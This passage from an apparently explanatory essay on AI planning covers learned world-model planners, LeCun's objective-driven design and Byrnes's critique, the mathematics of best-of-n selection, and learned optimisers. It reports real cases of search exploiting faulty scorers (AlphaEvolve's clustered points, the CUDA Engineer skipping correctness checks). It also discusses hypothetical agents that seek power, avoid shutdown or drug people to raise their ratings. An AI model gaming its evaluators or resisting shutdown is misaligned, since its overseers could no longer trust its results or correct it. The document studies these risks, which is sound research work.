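AlphaZero does best on the search test, winning more games when it searches more. MuZero also plays Go better with more search, even when its searches are up to a hundred times longer than those it trained on. On most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, however, search after training helped only a little, and large amounts of it could reduce the benefit.

The context test is the hardest to score. The ring-shaped group makes KataGo lose, but KataGo probably still chooses the moves its network rates as most likely to win. Its target is therefore unchanged if that target is the network's estimate. If the target is an actual win, an opponent can reliably set up positions in which KataGo's choices no longer help it win, and extra search only partly corrects this.

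## Planning towards a replaceable goal in a learned world model

MuZero's goal exists only in the parameters of its network, so nobody can give it a new one without retraining it. Designers can avoid this by training a model only to predict the results of actions. A separate cost function scores the predictions, and an optimiser searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. This design fits the aiming frame better than any other, because people supply the target after training and can change it for each task.

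V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner from Meta, is a well-documented example. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a kind of network that predicts a learned numerical summary of a scene instead of its pixels, and AC stands for "action-conditioned".

### From a photograph to a movement

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. First, an encoder learned to turn images into grids of numbers by filling in hidden parts of videos, using more than a million hours of internet footage. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor, solely for accuracy, on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand in every frame, so the predictor could learn how each movement changes the encoding of the scene. The data had no rewards or task labels, and some recordings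 showed failed attempts.

An operator sets a task by providing a photograph of the finished state. The encoder converts it into z_g, a grid of about 360,000 numbers, and the cost of a sequence of T actions is

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

Here, s is the current state of the hand, z is the encoding of the current camera image, and P is the encoding that the predictor expects after the last action. The bars mean subtracting one grid from the other, entry by entry, and adding up the sizes of the differences. The total is low if the model predicts that the plan will leave the scene resembling the photograph.

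The optimiser uses the cross-entropy method. It draws many candidate actions from a bell curve, scores each by how far its predicted result is from the goal, and keeps the few that come closest. It then moves the centre of the curve to their average, adjusts the width to their spread, and draws again. Suppose the hand can move only left or right and the goal is 6 cm to the right. If the first candidates are −4, 1, 5 and 9 cm, their distances from the goal are 10, 5, 1 and 3, so the program keeps 5 and 9 and centres the next round on 7. If the second round produces 5, 6, 8 and 9, it keeps 5 and 6. With a goal 3 cm to the left, the same program, using the same predictor, would have kept −4 and 1 in the first round and centred the next round to the left, on −1.5.

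The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, then takes a new picture and plans again, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. When Assran and colleagues mapped the planner's scores for different movements in one reaching task, the best-scoring movement pointed the right way but was only about half as long as the correct one. Replanning can make up such a shortfall.

The researchers also capped each movement at about 13 cm, because the model's training data contained few larger ones. This handwritten cap applies equally to every goal, whereas MuZero's learned move probabilities favour moves that served its training goal.

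### What the planner could and could not do

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, without further training. They compared it with Octo, a policy that also takes a goal image but learned by imitating demonstrations and does no search. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
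| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The same trained weights handled all seven tasks, and the operators changed only the goal images. Octo also accepts new goal images, so a policy without search can in principle be retargeted, as the mark-follower was in the grid. But Octo was much less competent than the planning system at most of its goals.

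The planner's failures came mostly from contact with objects. A slightly inaccurate movement made the gripper miss the rim of the cup, and it had to open its fingers wide enough to grasp the box. Pick-and-place went better than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp. The small sample of ten trials per laboratory may partly explain this, but people had also done part of the planning for pick-and-place. They supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination, and the program switched from one goal to the next on a fixed schedule.

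In a timed comparison, the planner looked only one action ahead. It tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per movement. A search this short is unlikely to find a route that must first lead away from the goal. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The planner was also sensitive to the camera's position, because it has to infer from the image which way the arm's axes point. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

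### Later planners

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, uses the same cost and optimiser but gives the planner only a picture of the final state, with no intermediate photographs. Its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on recordings from 12 types of robot. On a real arm, the largest succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. The pick-and-place rate is far below V-JEPA 2-AC's, which suggests that much of the older planner's success on this task came from people dividing it into stages, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

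One of their simulated tasks resembles the walled grid discussed earlier with the search test. A kitchen appliance stood between the robot's hand and its goal, and planners with small models got stuck behind it. Planners with larger models got around it, but only after the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. In another task the robot had to push an object, and no model succeeded until training compute reached about 10²² operations. Zholus and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on recorded data was a good guide to how well the robot would plan with it.

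Zholus and colleagues also tested two policies that take instructions in words. One, π₀.₅, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts, nearly double the planner's rate, but in none of its attempts to lift an object. They suspect that the verb "lift" was rare in its training data, and they caution that the policy and the planner are not directly comparable. If they are right about the verb, the policy's skill depended on which instructions its training had paired with which movements. Shard theorists expect this sort of dependence on context, although this policy learned by imitation. The planner does not have to interpret a verb, because its goal is given as an image.

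However, its cost also depends on training. The subtraction in the formula is handwritten, but the trained encoder determines which scenes count as close. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that entry-by-entry costs of this kind give weak guidance when the robot is far from its goal. The cost tracked the physical distance between hand and goal poorly even when computed from real images instead of predictions, so bad predictions could not fully explain the problem. On a set of robot-arm tasks, V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model, succeeded 35.2% of the time. A better predictor raised this to 58.3%, and the full Slot-JEPA system, which represents scenes in terms of objects, reached 86.1%. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) found a similar gap with a representation that includes touch information. With the same optimiser settings, its planner grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with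 27 for V-JEPA 2.1.

Another remedy is to include value estimates in the planner's cost function. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier planners of this type promising but limited. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises value-guided planning as training the representation so that the distance between two states approximates a learned value function for getting from one to the other. This function takes the goal as an input, so an operator can still replace the goal. But its errors come from training and may be larger for some goals than for others.

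### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, has proposed building much more capable systems on the same plan. He calls them "objective-driven" AI. In lecture slides, LeCun (2022) divides the cost into two parts and applies it to every predicted state, so that a plan's total is

Σ_t [ IC(s_t) + TC(s_t) ]

IC is the intrinsic cost, which programmers build in and learning cannot change. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost and can represent sub-goals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost could penalise.

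V-JEPA 2-AC implements only part of this design. It has no critic, and its cost covers only the last predicted state. A plan that bumps into a bystander gets the same cost as one that doesn't, as long as the final scenes look alike. In LeCun's version, a guardrail (a cost for crossing some limit) can add to a plan's cost at any step.

LeCun argues that such systems would be controllable and steerable because they choose actions by minimising objectives that people have written, including guardrails. The robot results give this some support, since an operator can immediately change what V-JEPA 2-AC does by changing its goal. But LeCun's design also includes a policy that learns to imitate the planner's best actions, so that the system can act without searching each time. If people changed the objectives, a system that relied on this policy would keep taking the actions it learned under the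 old ones until someone retrained it.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied in 2023 with *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable, kind AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper mentions possible drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure at human company and signs of human joy. Byrnes objects that a capable planner with a drive against hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. He thinks removing the drive wouldn't help much, because almost any strong goal gives a planner reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

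Byrnes had to guess how the social drives would be implemented. He imagines that people rate video frames on, for example, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy or praising the robot. The designers then train a network on these ratings, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. An AI could get excellent scores from this network by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, since they would be delirious with joy and full of praise.

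This network cannot change once installed, but it is still a learned evaluator, like V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder. Byrnes notes that the rating network has to judge scenes unlike any that people rated, and that the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the system has tried. A planner makes both problems harder because it searches for the plans that score best, including those that score well by mistake (discussed in the next section).

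A commenter on the post objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal variables as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this could make the ratings generalise better, but that people would find it harder to label such variables correctly. He added that the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of the variables fed into a fixed cost might change. Assran and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the encoder, but a system meant to learn new concepts may not be able to do that. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) answers Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture rather than defending LeCun's original.

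Byrnes restated his case in July 2026 in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, where he counts LeCun's company, AMI Labs, among the efforts he finds alarming. He adds that in most model-based reinforcement learning, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered does not affect the system's current goals. The critic would therefore have learned nothing from a guardrail that has never been triggered. LeCun's design partly addresses this because the intrinsic cost also scores predicted states directly, so the guardrail would penalize any violation that the model predicts within its planning horizon. Beyond that horizon, the planner relies only on the critic.

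Shard theory could also apply to the critic in this design. The critic is shaped by experience, so it may have learned to favour whatever accompanied low cost in the past. Byrnes thinks much of the discussion of shard theory concerns model-free systems without planning, and that this is why he and its proponents tend to talk past each other. He also doubts that a mixture of goals would be any safer than a single one, unless the mixture includes real concern for people.

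### Replacing a goal and specifying one

An operator who can replace a system's goal can still specify the wrong one. V-JEPA 2-AC lets an operator change where a cup should go. This works partly because a photograph can show the intended position, and because anyone watching can see within minutes whether the robot has put the cup there.

A photograph can't specify a person's welfare in this way. Suppose someone gave the planner a picture of a contented patient in a hospital bed. The cost would fall as the scene came to resemble the picture, and a patient smiling through pain would resemble it quite well. The colour of the blanket would also affect the cost, while the patient's health next month would not, because the picture can't show it. Researchers have to control what a goal image contains even for simple tasks. In their pushing task, Zholus and colleagues gave the robot the same pose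 at the start and in the goal image, so that the pictures differed only in the position of the object.

Byrnes sees a possible way to avoid writing a formula for welfare. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed finding a search process inside a trained network and redirecting it, which a later section covers. Byrnes remarked that the idea also works when programmers build the search themselves. They would find a concept in the world model and set its value by hand to very high, very low or neutral. This would let them use a concept the system had already learned to recognise, such as human welfare, instead of defining it in code.

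He lists several open problems with this plan. Someone has to decide which concepts get which values and reliably find those concepts among the model's variables. A concept may become less clear-cut when the system learns more or considers plans that would change the world in unfamiliar ways. The system also acts for an early period before it has learned the concepts that people want it to pursue.

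### Results on the four tests

V-JEPA 2-AC passes the location test more clearly than AlphaZero or MuZero, because its goal is a single grid of numbers that one line of code compares with the prediction. It is harder to find what the comparison rewards, because that depends on the encoder's parameters, of which there are about a billion. LeCun's fuller design would also put part of the objective in the critic. Byrnes argues that it still matters to know where the world model and the value function are stored and how each is updated. Another commenter on his post doubted that the labels would stay accurate, since a critic may learn to plan and an actor may come to maximise something other than the critic's output.

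This design does best on the replacement test, because a new photograph redirects the robot at once, without retraining. The new goal has to be something a camera can show, and the robot has to be able to reach it through movements that the model predicts well.

There is less evidence on the search test. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC ten times as many candidates per round as a planner built on Cosmos, a video-generation model. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at nearly every task, but the comparison changed the model as well as the amount of search. *BridgeV2W* (2026), which applies the same planning method to a different video model, attributes most of its errors to the search for actions rather than the world model, especially in tasks where the gripper has to rotate. Better search should help in those cases, but the Slot-JEPA results suggest a limit, because more search lowers the cost,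 and a lower cost doesn't always bring the hand closer to its goal.

The planner does worse on the context test than the path-searcher in the grid, whose evaluator doesn't use wall colour. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) found that visual disturbances such as noise can change the predicted costs and make the optimiser choose worse plans. Like a badly placed camera, noise probably disrupts the robot's pursuit of the goal without giving it a different one. But irrelevant objects in the goal photograph, such as a lamp that happened to be there, become part of the target because the cost covers the whole image.

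## Search that exploits errors in its evaluator

A planner that picks the highest-scoring of many plans tends to pick a good one, but also one that its evaluator overrates. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies homework answers and gets a good mark without learning the material. The student knows how the marking works and sets out to beat it, but a search procedure can produce the same result without information about how its evaluator works, because it keeps whatever scores best.

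### The mathematics of best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the simplest kind of search to analyse. A language model writes n answers to the same question, an evaluator scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring answer. The program doesn't look ahead or revise the answers, so n alone measures how much it searches.

Suppose the true value V of an answer is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator's score is U = V + E, where the error E is independent of V and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s². The scores then have standard deviation √(1 + s²), so the expected score of the highest-scoring of n answers is m√(1 + s²), where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

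Only part of this score is true value. When two independent normal quantities add up to a known total, the expected contribution of each is proportional to its variance. An answer with score u therefore has an expected true value of u/(1 + s²). Substituting the winner's expected score for u gives an expected true value of m/√(1 + s²).

| Answers compared (n) | m | True value, s = 1 | Score, s = 1 | True value, s = 3 | Score, s = 3 |
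|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 0.79 | 7.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 1.02 | 10.25 |

With 100 answers and s = 3, nine-tenths of the winner's score is error. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the winner's score by 5.38 but its true value by only 0.53. The true value still rises in every column. If errors are normal and independent of quality, more search makes the score more misleading but doesn't make the chosen answer worse on average.

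If the evaluator's unreliability, s, is known, a planner can correct for it by dividing each score by 1 + s². The correction changes the choice only if the evaluator is more reliable for some plans than for others. A plan that scores 4 where s = 0.5 has an expected true value of 3.2, while a plan that scores 8 where s = 3 has an expected true value of 0.8, so the planner should choose the first. But the correction requires the right value of s for each kind of plan. If the planner badly underestimates s for some unusual kind, a wide search will tend to find and choose plans of that kind.

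### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. Under a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare, but common enough for a wide search to find. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x². Among 10,000 answers, we'd expect about one error above 100, while the best true value would be around 3.85. The search therefore selects the answer with the largest error, almost regardless of its quality. Because the errors are independent of quality, that answer is on average no better than one picked at random. As the number of answers grows, the selected answer's score increases without limit and its expected true value falls back to zero.

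A faulty scorer can have the same effect. For example, an evaluator might be perfect except for a bug that one answer in 1,000 triggers, regardless of quality. The bug adds a bonus to the answer's score, and the bonuses are so large and uneven that the answer with the biggest bonus always wins. Selection works as intended only if none of the n answers triggers the bug, which has probability 0.999ⁿ, so the winner's expected true value is 0.999ⁿ · m.

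| Answers compared (n) | Chance that no answer triggers the bug | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.001 |

A developer who checked this evaluator on a few hundred ordinary answers might well find no mistakes, yet at n = 10,000 it does no better than chance. It would do worse than chance if bad answers were more likely to trigger the bug. Byrnes's example of an AI that drugs people to make them look joyful has this structure, since the harm itself causes the plan's high rating.

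Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a related result for training in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers often add a penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour while it learns to score well on a reward model. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward under such a penalty while being no more useful than the original model. Their measurements of existing reward models, however, were consistent with light-tailed errors. Each evaluator has to be measured to find out whether its errors are heavy-tailed in practice.

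### Measurements on language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, carried out the experiment that later work builds on. Human judgements of so many answers would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for true value and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then selected answers by a small model's score and looked at how the large model rated the winners. As selection increased, the large model's rating first rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. The rating followed the formula

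R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here, α and β are constants for a given reward model, and d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write. The rating peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d depends on the logarithm of n, it grows slowly, from 1.90 for 100 answers to 2.87 for 10,000.

The formula shows how the measurements depart from the normal model. The normal model accounts for the α term, because it makes true value almost proportional to d (m is about 1.3 times d for every n in the first table). The β term is an additional loss that grows with the square of d, which independent normal errors can't produce. Larger reward models were more robust to selection. The experiment's main weakness is that its "true value" came from another network, so it measured how two reward models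 diverge, which may differ from how either diverges from human judgement.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rise and fall for models in use, with no further training. The result covers a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. The paper proposes hedging, which means choosing the amount of selection so that it stops near the peak. Finding the peak requires some measurements of true value, which the evaluator was usually meant to replace. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from this problem when n is large. It offers a more cautious selection rule whose performance does not get worse as n grows. How well that rule works depends on how often the language model writes good answers.

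These results complicate the search test. Best-of-n passes it at any n if the objective is the evaluator's score, but it can pass at n = 10 and fail at n = 10,000 if the objective is what people wanted the score to measure.

Software tests are a different kind of evaluator, because they usually only accept or reject. Suppose a language model writes a correct program on 20% of attempts and a wrong program that passes the tests on 5%. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program has a 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, chance of being correct. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some program passes, but not that the passing program is correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the general point in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They also found that weaker models had a higher rate of false passes on two standard sets of programming problems, so resampling a weak model may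 never match a strong one.

### Evolutionary search and faulty scorers

Evolutionary search builds new candidates from the best ones so far, which can make a flaw in the scorer much easier to reach than with best-of-n, where every answer is sampled independently. Suppose exploiting a flaw takes three unusual steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Best-of-n would need about a million attempts to get all three in one answer. If each step raises the score a little, a search that keeps every improvement needs only about 300.

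AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over computer programs. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, a scorer supplied by the user evaluates the results, and the model then changes the high-scoring programs again. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying it to 67 mathematical problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, a coauthor, reported that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the team's scoring code.

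One problem in geometry asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the differences between their distances too small for the scorer to detect. The mathematicians had to do considerable work to build scorers that couldn't be exploited in this way, for example by using exact arithmetic. For a problem about moving a sofa round a corner, they counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. Otherwise, the search could have let the sofa pass through a wall between the moments when the scorer checked its position.

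In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves code for graphics processors. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

In both cases, people noticed the problem by inspecting the winning programs and recognising a degenerate solution. They could then repair the scorer and run the search again. People may not be able to do either for a plan whose consequences take years to appear.

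According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main system is more likely to exploit errors in a helper model, such as one that judges its outputs, if the helper directly provides the signal that the main system is optimised for. The risk also grows with the main system's abilities and computing resources. It is lower if the optimisation is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is an interpretability tool that only inspects the main system for unwanted objectives. This suggests keeping a second evaluator out of the search and using it only to check the plan that the search selects. However, if developers rerun the search until a plan passes the check, the second evaluator becomes part of the selection too, like the software tests in the example above.

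### Turner's argument against maximising evaluations

Turner went further in a series of essays from 2022, arguing that developers should not build agents whose purpose is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, however good the evaluator is. Like the agent in the diamond forecast example described earlier, such an agent pursues high ratings rather than the goal the ratings are meant to measure.

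He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she gets him to care about how highly she would rate his plans, and in the other he cares about working hard. The two boys behave alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously overrates plans that involve him, so the first boy starts spending more time near the gym. Once he is much cleverer, he discovers that writing certain strange symbols on a blackboard makes his mental model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for such symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

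Turner thinks the difficulty depends little on how complicated the goal is. In his view, a superintelligent planner with a wide range of possible actions would also exploit evaluators for petting dogs or planting flowers. He was about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He makes exceptions for an agent with only a few possible actions, which has little room to exploit anything, and for an evaluator that accepts one exactly specified plan and rejects all others, which contains no errors to find. Neither exception helps when people want a system to come up with plans they couldn't have specified themselves.

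His alternative starts from how he thinks people's values work. On his account, valuing candy consists of having thousands of small learned rules. One makes the person grab candy that is in front of them. Another makes them plan to get candy when they are hungry and it seems obtainable. A third makes them salivate when they hear the word "candy". If the third rule disappeared, the person would still value candy and wouldn't start pursuing a distorted substitute for it.

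Turner considers it a category mistake to talk of maximising such a value. The rules take in a situation and influence what the person does or thinks next, and they need not produce a number to maximise. Someone who searched for whatever input made the candy rules fire most strongly would probably find a bizarre stimulus rather than a future with lots of candy. People don't conduct that search. Their values guide them to make plans about candy. Turner infers that the values need not withstand adversarial inputs (inputs chosen to produce a wrong response), because no process inside the person searches for them.

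He adds that an agent able to reason about its own thinking will avoid such inputs. For example, a diamond-valuing agent could spend the next hour imagining a superintelligence designed to persuade it that a worthless plan is wonderful. It would then rate the plan very highly, but it can predict that the exercise won't produce diamonds, so it spends the hour on better ways of making them. Turner accepts that the agent, like people, will still sometimes choose a plan because it modestly overestimates the plan's value. He distinguishes these errors from the extreme ones that an agent finds by looking for them.

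### Grading plans and representing the grader

Byrnes pointed out that Turner's argument could apply to two kinds of agent. In the first, one part of the algorithm lists plans and another grades them. The second kind does this too, but its world model also represents its own grader, and its high-scoring plans are about what that grader will output. The boy who studies his mother's ratings is an agent of the second kind. Byrnes reports that Turner confirmed he meant only the second kind. Byrnes thinks that the human brain is the first kind, and that whether a particular brain is also the second kind depends on what it has learned.

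Turner then clarified that he objects to agents that optimise mainly or only the grader's output, not to every agent that uses a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not such an agent. He would become one if his only aim in life were to find the plan that he would rate as most fun. Under this definition, Turner would probably not object to AlphaZero, because its search tree contains board positions and moves but no representation of the value network that scores them.

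This clarification makes Turner's argument more precise but limits what it can rule out. The mathematics of best-of-n assumes only that a program compares scores and keeps the highest, so the overestimate appears even if the language model that writes the answers doesn't represent the evaluator. AlphaEvolve's clustered points don't require such a representation either, because moving points together raised the score and the search kept the changes. Agents of the first kind can therefore exploit errors in their evaluators, even though they lack the motive that Turner warns about. How much they lose to these errors depends on how many plans they compare, how those plans are produced and how large the errors can be.

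Turner answers that realistic agents consider a handful of plans, not all possible ones. In the normal model with s = 3, this reduces the expected overestimate from about 11 for the best of 10,000 plans to about 2.4 for the best of 3. One critic replied that considering only two or three plans provides no safety in itself, since they are not random and something must have generated them. If training has taught the generator to produce plans that the evaluator rates highly, much of the selection has already happened before the agent compares any plans. MuZero shows that this can occur, since its network learned to propose moves by imitating the results of search.

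The same critic questioned whether an agent that values diamonds directly avoids the problem. Suppose it finds that allowing slightly more impurity would make its factories more efficient. It then has to decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. Searching for efficient methods will keep leading to such borderline cases, and the agent will have to defend its concept of a diamond against them. A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent has a reason to do this well, because everything it does, including thinking about its own concepts, is aimed at making diamonds. This reply seems right for errors the agent can recognise. It is less reassuring if the agent's concept has shifted unnoticed, because the agent would then protect the shifted concept just as carefully.

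Byrnes also objected that Turner's proposal hides the conflict. The programmer and the agent each want diamonds as they understand them. If their understandings differ, the agent may do something that looks to the programmer like exploiting a loophole but that the agent would regard as an excellent new way to make diamonds. Turner compares such differences to those between a parent who likes latte and a child who likes mocha. The child isn't searching for drinks that the parent would dislike, so values can differ without any effort to widen the difference. But a capable planner can produce a bad result without wanting one, and Turner grants that an agent that valued paperclips would choose plans that are systematically bad for people.

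Turner's proposal removes the need for an evaluator that scores every conceivable plan correctly, but it requires training that gives the agent the right values. The critic asked what would prevent training from producing a boy who values challenges instead of hard work, and so signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner prefers his approach partly because he estimates that training can get the values close enough. He rated this task as moderately hard to hard, and the critic thought both approaches were hard.

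### Whether planning is direct optimisation under another name

A different objection is that any agent which plans over a world model is optimising its evaluator, however its designers describe it. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls a planner that searches afresh in each situation a direct optimiser. It calls a model-free policy an amortised optimiser, because the computation done in training serves all later uses.

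According to a post by Conjecture, shard theory mainly describes amortised optimisers, while for direct optimisers reward is "very much the optimization target". Conjecture also expects the two to fail differently. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser's behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its network generalises, so it is likely to stay closer to its earlier behaviour. This matches the difference between evaluating three familiar plans and evaluating 10,000 strange ones.

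The claim about reward is too simple for the systems covered so far, since MuZero's search maximises predictions that may differ from the reward. It is more accurate if "reward" means whatever the evaluator computes. Conjecture itself notes that practical planners are nearly always hybrids of the two, and considers a mainly amortised hybrid the most likely form for future general AI systems, though with high uncertainty.

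A commenter used the same distinction against Turner. On some tasks, an agent has no existing behaviour to copy and too few chances to learn by trial and error, so it has to plan over a world model and, without a true reward to consult, optimise a learned estimate. The commenter thinks this is manageable because exploiting an evaluator is essentially a form of overfitting. The usual remedies should therefore work, especially if the agent keeps a well-calibrated estimate of how uncertain its reward function is. He cites Go programs, whose reward function is exact, as a success. KataGo's losses to adversaries show that an exact rule for finished games isn't sufficient when a learned network scores most positions. Tracking uncertainty generalises the correction by 1 + s², and it fails where the agent is confident and wrong.

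Turner replied that he has nothing against planning over a world model, and he had published a rough program for a planner of the kind he favours. It starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a generative model to propose five modifications. It then predicts the consequences of each and adopts the first one that its "diamond shard" scores above the current plan, repeating this until it finds no further improvement. His critic thought this was an ordinary planner, because the loop raises the output of a scoring function, and didn't understand why Turner wouldn't count it as the kind of agent he warns against.

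Turner answered that an agent is more than a plan generator and a grader that designers can swap independently. A generator that developed alongside a diamond shard would propose plans about diamonds, because training reinforced those plans. A generator that developed in an agent rewarded for high ratings would have learned tricks for raising ratings and might well propose studying the grader's code. He also compared the loop to gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, which reduces the error at every step but doesn't reliably find the lowest possible error. But he admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of the agents he objects to. The critic accepted that the generators would differ but said the case for safety must then rest on what training reinforced, which Turner's comparison of the two designs had left out.

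The objection is correct about the structure of Turner's program, which is a small evolutionary search that keeps one candidate at a time. The loop increases the score from its scoring function, whether we call that function a shard or an evaluator. Turner's reply is about which plans the loop will ever consider, and the AlphaEvolve cases help separate two kinds of exploit. Plans such as building a superintelligence to deceive one's own diamond shard are far from anything a diamond-making agent would normally propose, so a generator trained on diamonds may never reach them. The clustered points in AlphaEvolve were close to ordinary solutions, since anyone working on that problem would move points around. A well-trained generator protects much less against errors like these, because the search can reach them through a series of sensible-looking improvements.

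## Planning that networks learn without being given a search procedure

Programmers wrote the search procedures in AlphaZero, V-JEPA 2-AC and AlphaEvolve, but a network can also learn to plan without being given such a procedure. The network is still a policy that maps observations to actions, but it may work out a sequence of future moves before it acts. It is harder to tell whether such a network has a target, because nobody wrote the part that would represent the target.

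### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two optimisers. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, which searches for parameters that do well on the training objective. If the network it produces also runs its own optimisation, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimiser. An image classifier is the product of optimisation but generally optimises nothing when it labels a picture. The problem of inner alignment arises with a learned optimiser because the network itself optimises when it runs.

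The network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on the AlphaZero design, has learned to look ahead by itself, even though it normally works inside a hand-coded tree search (the experiments are described below). This is evidence that supplying a network with a search procedure doesn't necessarily stop it from learning its own. Leela's training may even encourage the network to look ahead. Like AlphaZero's network, it learns to imitate a tree search, so it has to predict in one pass the result the search would reach after examining many positions.

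### Wentworth's proposal

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes that developers with very good tools for reading a network's internals could align it if they "just retarget the search" it has learned. They would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find its search process, and rewire that process to take the concept as its goal. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the internal objective directly.

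The proposal assumes that the network has a general-purpose search process and that its concepts correspond well enough to human ones. Wentworth expects that developers would have to compose the target from the network's concepts, since the network may not have a single concept that matches. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". Developers might also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search is still forming. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because people could still choose the wrong target.

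Wentworth gave his reasons for expecting such a process in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search*. He defines general-purpose search as anything that accepts a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan for achieving it. His example of efficient search is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. The person has little free time and many stores to choose from, so they look for a gap in their calendar first and then pick a store near where they will be. This rules out most plans without considering them one by one. Many readers had instead pictured a program that generates complete plans and throws away the bad ones, which would be hopelessly slow.

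Wentworth's main argument, which develops one by Hubinger and colleagues, is that training favours compact solutions. If a solution needs fewer parameters, the remaining ones can take almost any value, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. For a network that faces many different problems, one general method can be more compact than a separate method for each. Search also tends to break a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a program can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The same process can solve both if it accepts any destination, so he expects training to produce retargetable search.

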